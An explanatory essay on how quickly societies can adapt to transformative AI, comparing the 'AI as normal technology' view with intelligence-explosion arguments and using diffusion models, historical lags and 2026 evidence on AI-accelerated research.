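# How fast societies can adapt to transformative AI, and what limits the speed

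## What adaptation means and how its speed is measured

Societal adaptation to transformative AI means adjusting skills, firms, laws and public institutions to artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This takes time because workers have to learn other trades, firms have to reorganize their work, and legislatures have to agree on rules. If AI improves and spreads over several decades, much of this adjustment can happen along the way, as it did with the railways. If the change takes a few years, many adjustments may come too late to prevent harm.

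In 1922 the American sociologist William F. Ogburn proposed the hypothesis of cultural lag. He used the term "adaptive culture" for the customs, laws and forms of government through which people adjust to the material things they use, such as factories and machines. The machines tend to change first, and the laws fit them badly until they change too. Ogburn's main test case was industrial accidents. Machinery had made factory work dangerous, yet injured Americans had to sue their employers, which could take years. Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, but American states followed only from about 1910, so the delay was not due to a lack of the idea. Ogburn's explanations included a mismatch of interests, because wage earners felt the need but society as a whole had to pass the law, and the fact that most state legislatures met only every two years.

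Measuring a lag in years requires two dates, and the first is hard to fix. For American forests, Ogburn took the national conservation congress of 1904 as the rough beginning of a conservation policy. No event marked when unrestricted cutting had stopped making sense, so Ogburn placed that point around the 1870s and arrived at a lag of at least a quarter of a century. That starting date is a judgement about when the country should have acted. Critics found the whole concept of cultural lag subjective. The historical study *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* attributes its long life to the fact that it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. An encyclopedia article, *Cultural Lag*, objects that parts of a culture can change at different rates without any of them being "behind". Both objections weaken sweeping claims that society trails technology. They apply less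 to a narrower measure, the adaptation lag, which is the time between one named change in technology and the adjustment to it. Because the change is named, readers can dispute the choice of dates.

### Transformative AI, takeoff, diffusion, adaptation

Researchers define transformative AI by its effects, but they differ on whether those effects must already have happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, traces the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 described AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The research group Epoch AI includes any system that would cause such a change if it were widely deployed. Convergence Analysis, another research group, requires AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes" across society.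 A laboratory could therefore have transformative AI by Epoch's definition before anyone outside had used it, while under the stricter definition, which requires actual change, nobody can be sure the label fits until the change is under way. Neither definition requires AI that matches people at everything, since AI that automated a large fraction of present tasks could qualify.

Takeoff is the rise of AI capabilities from roughly human level to far beyond it. It is fast if it takes months or a few years, and gradual if it takes decades. Others define these speeds differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. Sarma and colleagues note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for minutes to days and called months to years "moderate". The AI researcher Paul Christiano measured takeoff by world output instead, calling it slow if output doubles over four years before it ever doubles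 in one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be an upheaval.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use. Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in separating it from two earlier steps, invention and innovation. In nuclear power, the invention was Enrico Fermi's Chicago reactor, which showed that people could control a nuclear chain reaction. The innovation came sixteen years later, when the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began to sell electricity. Diffusion took about forty more years, by the end of which over a hundred reactors supplied about a fifth of American power.

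Adaptation covers the changes in skills, organisations, laws and defences that reduce the harm of a technology in use or raise its benefit. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define it as lowering the expected damage from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Their framework borrows from the distinction between cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate. The definition excludes measures that change the capability or how widely it spreads. Training a company's staff to recognise fraudulent emails is therefore adaptation, but blocking a model from writing them is not, because that changes what is available to users. Adaptation can be reactive, or it can begin before the harm does, in which case there is no lag.

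### Three clocks

These definitions separate how fast capabilities rise, how fast they come into use, and how fast people and institutions adjust. Forecasts often conflate them. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Adaptation still needs to be measured separately, because people have to adjust to the effect on jobs, and that may take years more.

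Governments should track different measures of speed for different risks. Sarma and colleagues advise tying security measures to AI capabilities, because a dangerous system can do damage before many people have it. Labour and education policy can follow observed economic effects, which leaves more time.

The first two clocks can run at very different rates:

| | Slow diffusion | Rapid diffusion |
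|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Capabilities leap ahead inside laboratories while most workplaces change little. Outsiders see few signs until companies decide to deploy. | Capabilities and use rise together, and AI systems may help to remove obstacles to their own use. Institutions have the least time. |
| **Gradual takeoff** | AI improves and spreads over decades, like earlier technologies that most of the economy came to use. Institutions have the most time. | Each modest improvement goes into use almost at once. The economy changes a great deal without any dramatic jump in capability. |

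In the top-left case, AI systems might take over most of the research at the company that builds them and make a decade's progress in a year. To use these systems, a hospital would still need regulatory approval, an answer on who is liable for mistakes, and a new division of labour among its staff. Physical work would also require manufacturing robots. Doctors and nurses might have years to adjust, while the people responsible for cyber defence might have weeks.

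Researchers disagree about how far AI capability and use can diverge. According to Sarma and colleagues, those who expect a gradual takeoff generally think that the two move closely together, while those who expect a rapid one think they could separate. Very capable systems might also speed up their own deployment. Convergence Analysis argues that "adoption" is the wrong concept if transformative AI takes the form of powerful autonomous agents, because the pace would then depend on what the agents want and can do. This limits how far the diffusion curves discussed below apply, since they describe people and firms deciding to use a tool.

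### The S-curve and three reference cases

The use of a new technology usually grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling. Plotted over time this makes an S. The standard formula for it is the logistic equation:

da/dt = κa(1−a)

Here a is the share of eventual use already reached, from 0 to 1, and da/dt is the speed at which that share grows. The constant κ (kappa) scales that speed. Growth is slow at the start because there are few users to imitate (a is small), and slow near the end because few non-users remain (1−a is small). It is fastest at the halfway point, where a(1−a) equals one quarter and the speed is κ/4.

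The time from 10 to 90 percent follows in a few steps. Dividing both sides by a(1−a) and integrating gives

ln[a/(1−a)] = κt + constant

The fraction a/(1−a) compares the part of eventual use already reached with the part still to come, and by this equation it grows exponentially at rate κ. At 10 percent it is 1/9. At 90 percent it is 9. It therefore has to grow 81-fold, and since the natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39,

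time from 10% to 90% = ln(81)/κ ≈ 4.39/κ

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, who builds a model of worker displacement on the same curve, compares κ = 0.30 with κ = 1 and gets 14.6 and 4.4 years, as the rule predicts. Turning the rule round gives the κ for any chosen duration, and three durations serve as reference cases:

| Transition | 10% to 90% | κ per year | Peak speed, in points of eventual use per year | 10% to 50% |
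|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 30 years | 0.15 | 3.7 | 15 years |
| Compressed | 10 years | 0.44 | 11 | 5 years |
| Fast | 3 years | 1.46 | 37 | 1.5 years |

These figures are yardsticks, not forecasts. They help show in which of the three worlds a given measure, such as a retraining programme that takes four years to set up, would arrive in time. As the last column shows, a government that waits until AI has reached a tenth of its eventual use has fifteen years before the halfway point in the gradual case and eighteen months in the fast one.

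Grubler measures diffusion by the same 10-to-90 interval and finds 31 years for the American canal network, 55 for railways and 64 for surfaced roads. Cars took only 12 years to displace horses. The gradual transition would therefore take about as long as the canals did, and the compressed one slightly less time than the switch from horses to cars. Grubler's essay also includes an example faster than the three-year case. In 1830, a wave of attacks on threshing machines, which people could join without building anything, spread through the English countryside with a 10-to-90 interval of 13 days.

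The curve has weaknesses as a measure. Its ceiling is visible only afterwards, so nobody can be certain what fraction of eventual use AI has reached. The ceiling may also move. After cars replaced horses, they created suburbs and long commutes, and their numbers kept growing. Even estimates of present use depend on what surveys count. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which 17 percent of American businesses, and about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees, reported using AI in December 2025. It also cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, mostly of large firms, in which 88 percent reported using AI in at least one business function. Such surveys count a firm where one department drafts emails with a chatbot as a user, just like a firm that has rebuilt itself around AI.

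In the February 2026 version of the same paper, Levy Yeyati describes κ as the combined result of many firms' decisions about when and how deeply to adopt AI, and as something that regulation, liability rules and public purchasing can influence within limits.

### Why adaptation lags differ in kind

No single formula describes the third clock, because different lags end for different reasons.

Some adaptations end only when old equipment wears out. Catalytic converters, the devices that clean car exhaust, took 12 years to spread through the American fleet, as long as cars had taken to replace horses. Grubler attributes this to owners switching when they needed a replacement anyway, since a working horse and a car both last about ten to twelve years. A car bought at the start of a fast AI transition would have about three quarters of its life left when the transition ended. Factories, vehicles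 and power stations are subject to this limit, but much AI software is not, because it reaches users over the internet. Sarma and colleagues note that the chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

Other lags end when a generation retires. If a working life lasts forty years and workers are spread evenly across ages, about 2.5 percent of the workforce leaves each year. New entrants with new training would then replace about three quarters of the workforce during a gradual transition, a quarter during a compressed one, and less than a tenth during a fast one. In a fast transition, people already in mid-career would have to do nearly all the adjusting, which gets harder with age. By Levy Yeyati's measure, about 4 percent of workers aged 20 to 34 in a January 2024 survey of displaced American workers had left the labour force, compared with 18 percent of those aged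 55 to 67. Some of the older group would have retired soon anyway, so the gap overstates the effect of age on the ability to adjust.

Laws, by contrast, change in a single step within a jurisdiction. Nothing happens for years, and then the rule binds everyone from a given date. Across jurisdictions, these steps add up to something like a diffusion curve, which can be very slow. According to Grubler, the first American state to require school attendance did so in 1847 and the last in 1927. That eighty-year span runs from first to last, so it is not directly comparable with the 10-to-90 figures. Paying owners to scrap working equipment can shorten an equipment lag, but a legal lag depends on agreement, which can take anywhere from a week to a lifetime.

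A tenfold increase in the speed of AI would not speed up every adjustment tenfold, and people disagree about what would happen then. One view is that institutions will slow AI to their own pace, because firms, regulators and the public control how quickly it comes into use. The opposing view is that AI will move faster than institutions can adapt, because competition and AI's own abilities will overcome the usual barriers. A third view is that governments should manage the speed of change so that adjustment can keep up.

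## The view that institutions will slow AI to their own pace

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet as a technology that could transform the economy, but they expect the change to take decades, however fast the models improve. They argue that a new capability changes nothing in a hospital or a law firm until somebody has built it into a product, staff have learned to use the product, and the organisation and the rules around it have adapted.

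### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the usual sequence of invention, innovation and diffusion, but they split diffusion in two. In early adoption, individuals learn to use a product. In adaptation, organisations, laws and norms change around it. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example, a measure and the main obstacles for each stage:

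| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Application | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps professionals | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tool; safety |
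| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The limit on invention matters least to the argument. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades in favor of more fashionable ideas, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that similar herding may slow progress now. But they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so they would keep their forecast however fast new methods arrived.

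Developers turning inventions into applications face what the essay calls the capability-reliability gap, in which a system may do a task well on average but still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows driving in more realistic conditions, which yields data for improving the software. But this process took over two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone and developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. High exam scores do not establish that a system is reliable in practice. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but much of a lawyer's work, such as preparing a filing, has no single correct answer to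 mark it against.

Narayanan has since tried to measure this gap. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, he described two ways an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, could be 70 percent accurate. It might succeed every time on 70 tasks out of 100, so a firm could hand over those 70. Or it might have a 30 percent chance of failing on any task, which would make it of little use without someone checking its work. The benchmarks his team examined gave both agents the same score, so the team measured consistency separately. It also measured how well agents handled small changes, how well they judged their own success, and how much harm their failures did. Across models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.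 This is the best quantitative support for the view, although the data stop in mid-2026 and don't explain why reliability would have to keep rising slowly.

AI can improve in some ways only through real use. Organisations depend on unwritten knowledge, which developers may have to acquire sector by sector or even firm by firm, and privacy rules restrict what they can collect. Discovering something new takes even longer when it requires experiments on people, as with medicines or economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

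Users also need time to change their habits and learn where a tool goes wrong, and they have to be more careful when mistakes could do serious harm. *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman's analysis of the essay, quotes its example of a tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

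Adaptation is the least predictable stage. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods, which took decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that individual habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while reforming an institution often requires many parties to agree and may not happen for a very long time. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are plain.

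A delay at one stage also holds up the others, because developers improve products by watching people use them. With electricity, computers and the internet, this cycle ran for several decades. In his keynote, Narayanan gives "a couple of decades" for AI. If that means AI would take twenty years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual use, the pace falls between the gradual and the compressed transition. At its fastest, AI use would grow each year by five or six percent of its eventual level.

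### Why self-improving AI would still have to wait

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that many of these obstacles lie outside AI systems, so AI cannot remove them through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. An AI system might propose a cancer drug in an afternoon, but testing it could still require thousands of patients and, by Narayanan's figure, 10 to 15 years.

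In the keynote, Narayanan separates self-improvement from three things that people often assume will follow from it: humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond human ones. He argues that none of the four implies any other. AI systems might make their successors much faster and cheaper, because a computer can check speed and cost automatically, without making them better at work that nobody knows how to score. He also thinks present models could transform the economy once people have dealt with the obstacles to using them, so much of the adjustment would still lie ahead even if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

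Programming is his main test case, because programmers adopted AI agents unusually early. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. Writing and debugging made up perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would go only 1.5 times as fast. In a later note on automation figures from the AI company Anthropic, he says that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but that they release software only moderately faster and the gains for users remain unclear. He expects AI in other cognitive jobs to take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people to keep the work in between, which is hard to define but essential.

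Radiology fits this pattern so far. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon outperform them. According to *Prospect* magazine (2025), the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. This shows that demand for people can grow while AI takes over part of their job, but it is weaker evidence about AI that could do the whole job.

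The authors have become more cautious about self-improvement. In their guide, they presented their argument as holding even if AI improved itself, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" there was a break with the past, for instance through self-improvement. The later note describes fully automated self-improvement as the point at which humans could lose control. Narayanan suggests regulating that process instead of setting thresholds for computing power. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But the argument is now harder to read as saying that governments can leave the pace of AI research alone.

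### Resilience and help for diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most harm to arise where people use AI, so they want most of the defences there too. They call this resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Their proposals include early warning systems, mandatory reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, which would be useful whether AI develops slowly or quickly. They also favour competition and openly released models, but admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

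They reject nonproliferation, which means restricting who can obtain powerful AI. Much of the knowledge needed to build capable models is public, and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, so they expect some people to get around any restriction. They also argue that if most products depended on a few permitted models, a flaw in one would affect many users at once.

The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is to help useful AI spread. Regulation can do this by settling legal doubts. A US law passed in 2000 helped online commerce by giving electronic signatures legal force, and drone use grew after the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016. They also recommend stronger safety nets for people who lose out, and public spending on things that become more valuable as automation grows, such as worker training, open government data and reliable electricity grids.

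In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation, STABL, to study how institutions should change. They criticise people who point to an obstacle and stop there. In their view, someone who notes that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs should then ask how to make trials faster.

This advice is in tension with the forecast, because the delays that reformers want to remove also give people time to adjust. Faster drug trials would put few people out of work, but looser rules on AI in law or accounting would make services cheaper while giving lawyers and accountants fewer years to prepare.

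Slow institutions offer little protection against deliberate misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal at all in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he accepts their argument about jobs but thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary government action. They grant that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Their case against such intervention depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each capability, and on governments paying for resilience, which they say governments have been reluctant to do.

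### Replies to the argument

The comparison with electrification may mislead, because software needs no new factories. A manufacturer had to redesign a plant around electric motors, whereas a company can give its staff access to a new AI model within a day. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that "deployment is not diffusion". Many of ChatGPT's first 100 million users were curious early adopters, and the next 100 million took about a year. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day. But the guide adds that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5, released in 2025, began to select them automatically. This overcame what had looked like slow learning by users, which suggests that developers can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption by changing the product.

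Newman suggests that AI agents might also adapt themselves to an organisation's existing jobs, whereas with earlier technologies people had to reorganise jobs around the machine. In the pseudonymous reply *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI could not do anything a person can, including managing other AI systems. Developers could pay people to record themselves at work and train models on the recordings, which would capture the unwritten knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor count as a barrier.

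They answer that agents remain unreliable and that someone has to understand the work well enough to take responsibility for it. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. They criticised Google for withholding the code and the instructions, but accepted that agents can now work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Such agents could plausibly connect a hospital's computer systems, which is often a large part of the cost of adopting new software, but they could not settle who is liable when a patient is harmed. The argument that agents will speed up adoption is therefore much stronger for technical barriers than for legal ones.

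Competition could hurt organisations that wait. Newman imagines them losing business to nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation, or companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that industries from steamboats to meatpacking went through similar races, which ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of poor safety. In self-driving cars, the cautious company Waymo leads, while Cruise, which expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and later closed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect less of a race between countries, since accidents mostly harm the country that permits them, but their analysis excludes military AI.

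The essay itself contains a counterexample. Competition from TikTok pushed other social media companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms in their feeds, and regulators were slow to respond, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. Safety rules also do little to stop a company from lawfully using AI to charge less than its rivals. In such markets, slow adopters may have to adopt AI faster or go out of business.

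A company founded around AI can enter a market without waiting for older firms to change, because it has no departments to reorganise or old habits to overcome. Customers could switch to it. Proponents of this view reply, in part, that most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI, so a new bank or clinic would face many of the same legal limits as an old one. But plenty of work, such as marketing or design, is less regulated, and a newcomer could grow quickly there.

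Narayanan's keynote considers an extreme case in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people. He calls this dystopian even if the systems do what their makers intended, and wants politics to prevent it. But being harmful does not make such companies unlikely. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads him, in one interview, as foreseeing chief executives who leave most of their big decisions to AI. Their companies would be close to being run by AI in all but name. Newman concludes that the view rests on a prediction that no fast path leads to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and on a choice to keep people in control and maintain safety measures even when dropping them would be advantageous.

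### What would count against the view

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions: that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, expects the evidence to refute both. Such evidence would undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superintelligence more than their forecast of slow diffusion, and the reply concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035.

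Rapid adoption in consequential work would be more damaging to this view. In April 2025 the authors had seen no examples of it, even where regulation was absent, and they named the adoption rate of new applications as a key measure. If hospitals or banks handed important decisions to AI within a year or two of a capability's first appearance, the safety limit on adoption would have failed. The view would also be weaker if reliability caught up with accuracy, which would remove much of the gap between a capable model and a usable product, or if new AI-based firms took large shares of established markets within a few years. In software, much better products for users would be stronger evidence than more code, because the amount of code has already grown without settling the matter.

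Narayanan and Kapoor say that successful self-improvement would make it more likely that they are wrong, and they expect that if they are wrong, they are entirely wrong rather than slightly. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that agents achieved at most 15 percent of the gains from a training method that human researchers had devised. But in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models recently made two years' progress in one, mostly because of AI assistance. Narayanan and Kapoor's view allows for any speed of invention, so faster research alone would not refute it. If new products, their use in serious work and the reorganisation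 of firms also began to speed up, that would be strong evidence against it.

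## The view that AI will outrun human institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI companies may invent things ever faster, but expect hospitals, firms and legislatures to determine how soon those inventions matter. The opposing view is that inventions can cause trouble long before most of the economy has adopted them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research would set off a burst of technological change too fast for human decision-making. They expect it to bring new weapons, new ways for a small group to seize power, and questions that no law covers, such as what rights digital beings should have.

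MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if AI far smarter than humans did what its developers intended, people would face a great many hard decisions in very little time. Many people who expect such AI think instead that everything depends on whether developers can make it do what they intend.

### A century of research in a decade

The argument starts from the slow growth of total human research effort today. This effort, the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity, rises by about 4 percent a year. For comparison, MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort as the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution working remotely.

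AI effort is growing much faster, for two reasons. Running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) when OpenAI released it in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about four cents. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends let companies run 25 times as many AI workers of the same ability as they could a year earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard this as a low estimate, because companies could also use the gains to make each AI worker smarter.

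While AI does only a small part of the world's research, this growth has little effect on the total. Once AI effort equals human effort, the total grows at nearly the AI's rate. By a rough calculation, a century of human effort growing by 4 percent a year would produce as much research as about 1,260 years at today's level. AI effort that started equal to human effort and grew 25-fold a year would reach the same total in just over two and a half years.

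Growth might slow before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they run into limits such as the supply of electricity. If algorithms became 1,000 times more efficient over the same decade, the combined gain would be ten-million-fold, or about fivefold a year, compared with more than tenfold a year now. Even at fivefold a year, AI research effort would match the century's total in under five years. The forecast therefore depends less on the exact growth rate than on AI becoming able to do a researcher's whole job and on research effort turning into results.

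Research results are harder to speed up than research effort, because some experiments cannot begin until others have finished, and researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in drug development or high-energy physics. Their claim of a century's progress in less than ten years is more modest than one would expect from the figures for effort alone.

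### Faster technology, the same people

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

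The danger is that technology would accelerate while people still thought, learned and negotiated at their usual speed. If people sped up too, history would run the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Fixed schedules make this worse. If technology moved ten times as fast, a legislature that met every two years, like those Ogburn described, would face two decades' worth of change between sessions. Institutions also learn from their mistakes, but often over a human lifetime, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think would be too slow.

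The most striking examples in the thought experiment come from war and diplomacy, where the argument is strongest. The atomic bomb changed world politics when one government had only a handful, and nobody had to redesign a factory or retrain a profession first. Antibiotics and computers, by contrast, had to spread through hospitals and offices, and inventing them ten times faster would not have made them spread ten times faster. The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to, because slow diffusion might protect accountants for years without protecting a defence ministry.

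### When AI progress would sustain itself

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast requires AI to become a very good researcher soon, which is more likely if AI can speed up its own development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies hired no more researchers and bought no more chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find still better algorithms. Whether each round goes faster than the last depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, so progress might not accelerate even if AI research were fully automated. The mathematician I. J. Good overlooked this in 1965 when he wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion.

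In simplified form, progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × research gain per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes this term about 1. The last term comes from data on past models, which gained about 6.5 points each time algorithms became 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale). The middle term, the gain in research effort from one more point, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

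Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In this model of AI progress, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity has actually risen by about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

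Cunningham and colleagues say the survey figure is very likely too high because it rests on engineers' own impressions. But they also think the gain per point is rising, which an average may not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points and none from the first eight, each recent point would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. It is based on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model. A 2026 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues also cite covers the whole process and puts the gain at tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. But research effort may also be growing faster than it was, which would raise the threshold.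 Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun but could begin soon. Their conclusion that it has probably not begun is weak, because a plausible change to one input reverses it.

An acceleration could also end soon after it began. AI may speed up only some parts of the work, so that the remaining parts limit the pace. Some improvements also have a ceiling, since software that runs at half its maximum efficiency can get at most twice as fast. Companies may also run short of computing power for experiments. By one estimate cited in the paper, experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of its models only 10 percent.

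### How fast AI research was moving in late 2026

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's staff use AI agents. By mid-August, the agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. Before June, they had done less work in total than the staff. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although they also had more computing power. Agents did very little of the high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

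OpenAI published further figures in November. According to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents working unaided in October completed an estimated 46 percent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success depended heavily on the kind of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

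Agents that complete 46 percent of tasks do not necessarily make research 46 percent faster. If a researcher's work consisted entirely of such tasks, and agents did 46 percent of them instantly, the researcher would finish about 1.85 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may keep the hardest, or larger, because agents can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

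A second kind of evidence is the models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a possible basis for shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

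AI may not have caused most of this dramatic change. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The slow years before the jump fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Those gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not measure this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*,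 gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Loss can therefore stay flat while models improve a great deal, and a sudden fall in loss may exaggerate how much faster they are improving overall.

Public benchmarks also show faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models have improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argued in late 2026 that each leading company had sped up only once. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's jump. If Anthropic's jump came only from mastering the same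 training method a year later, it would not be evidence that AI had begun to accelerate AI research.

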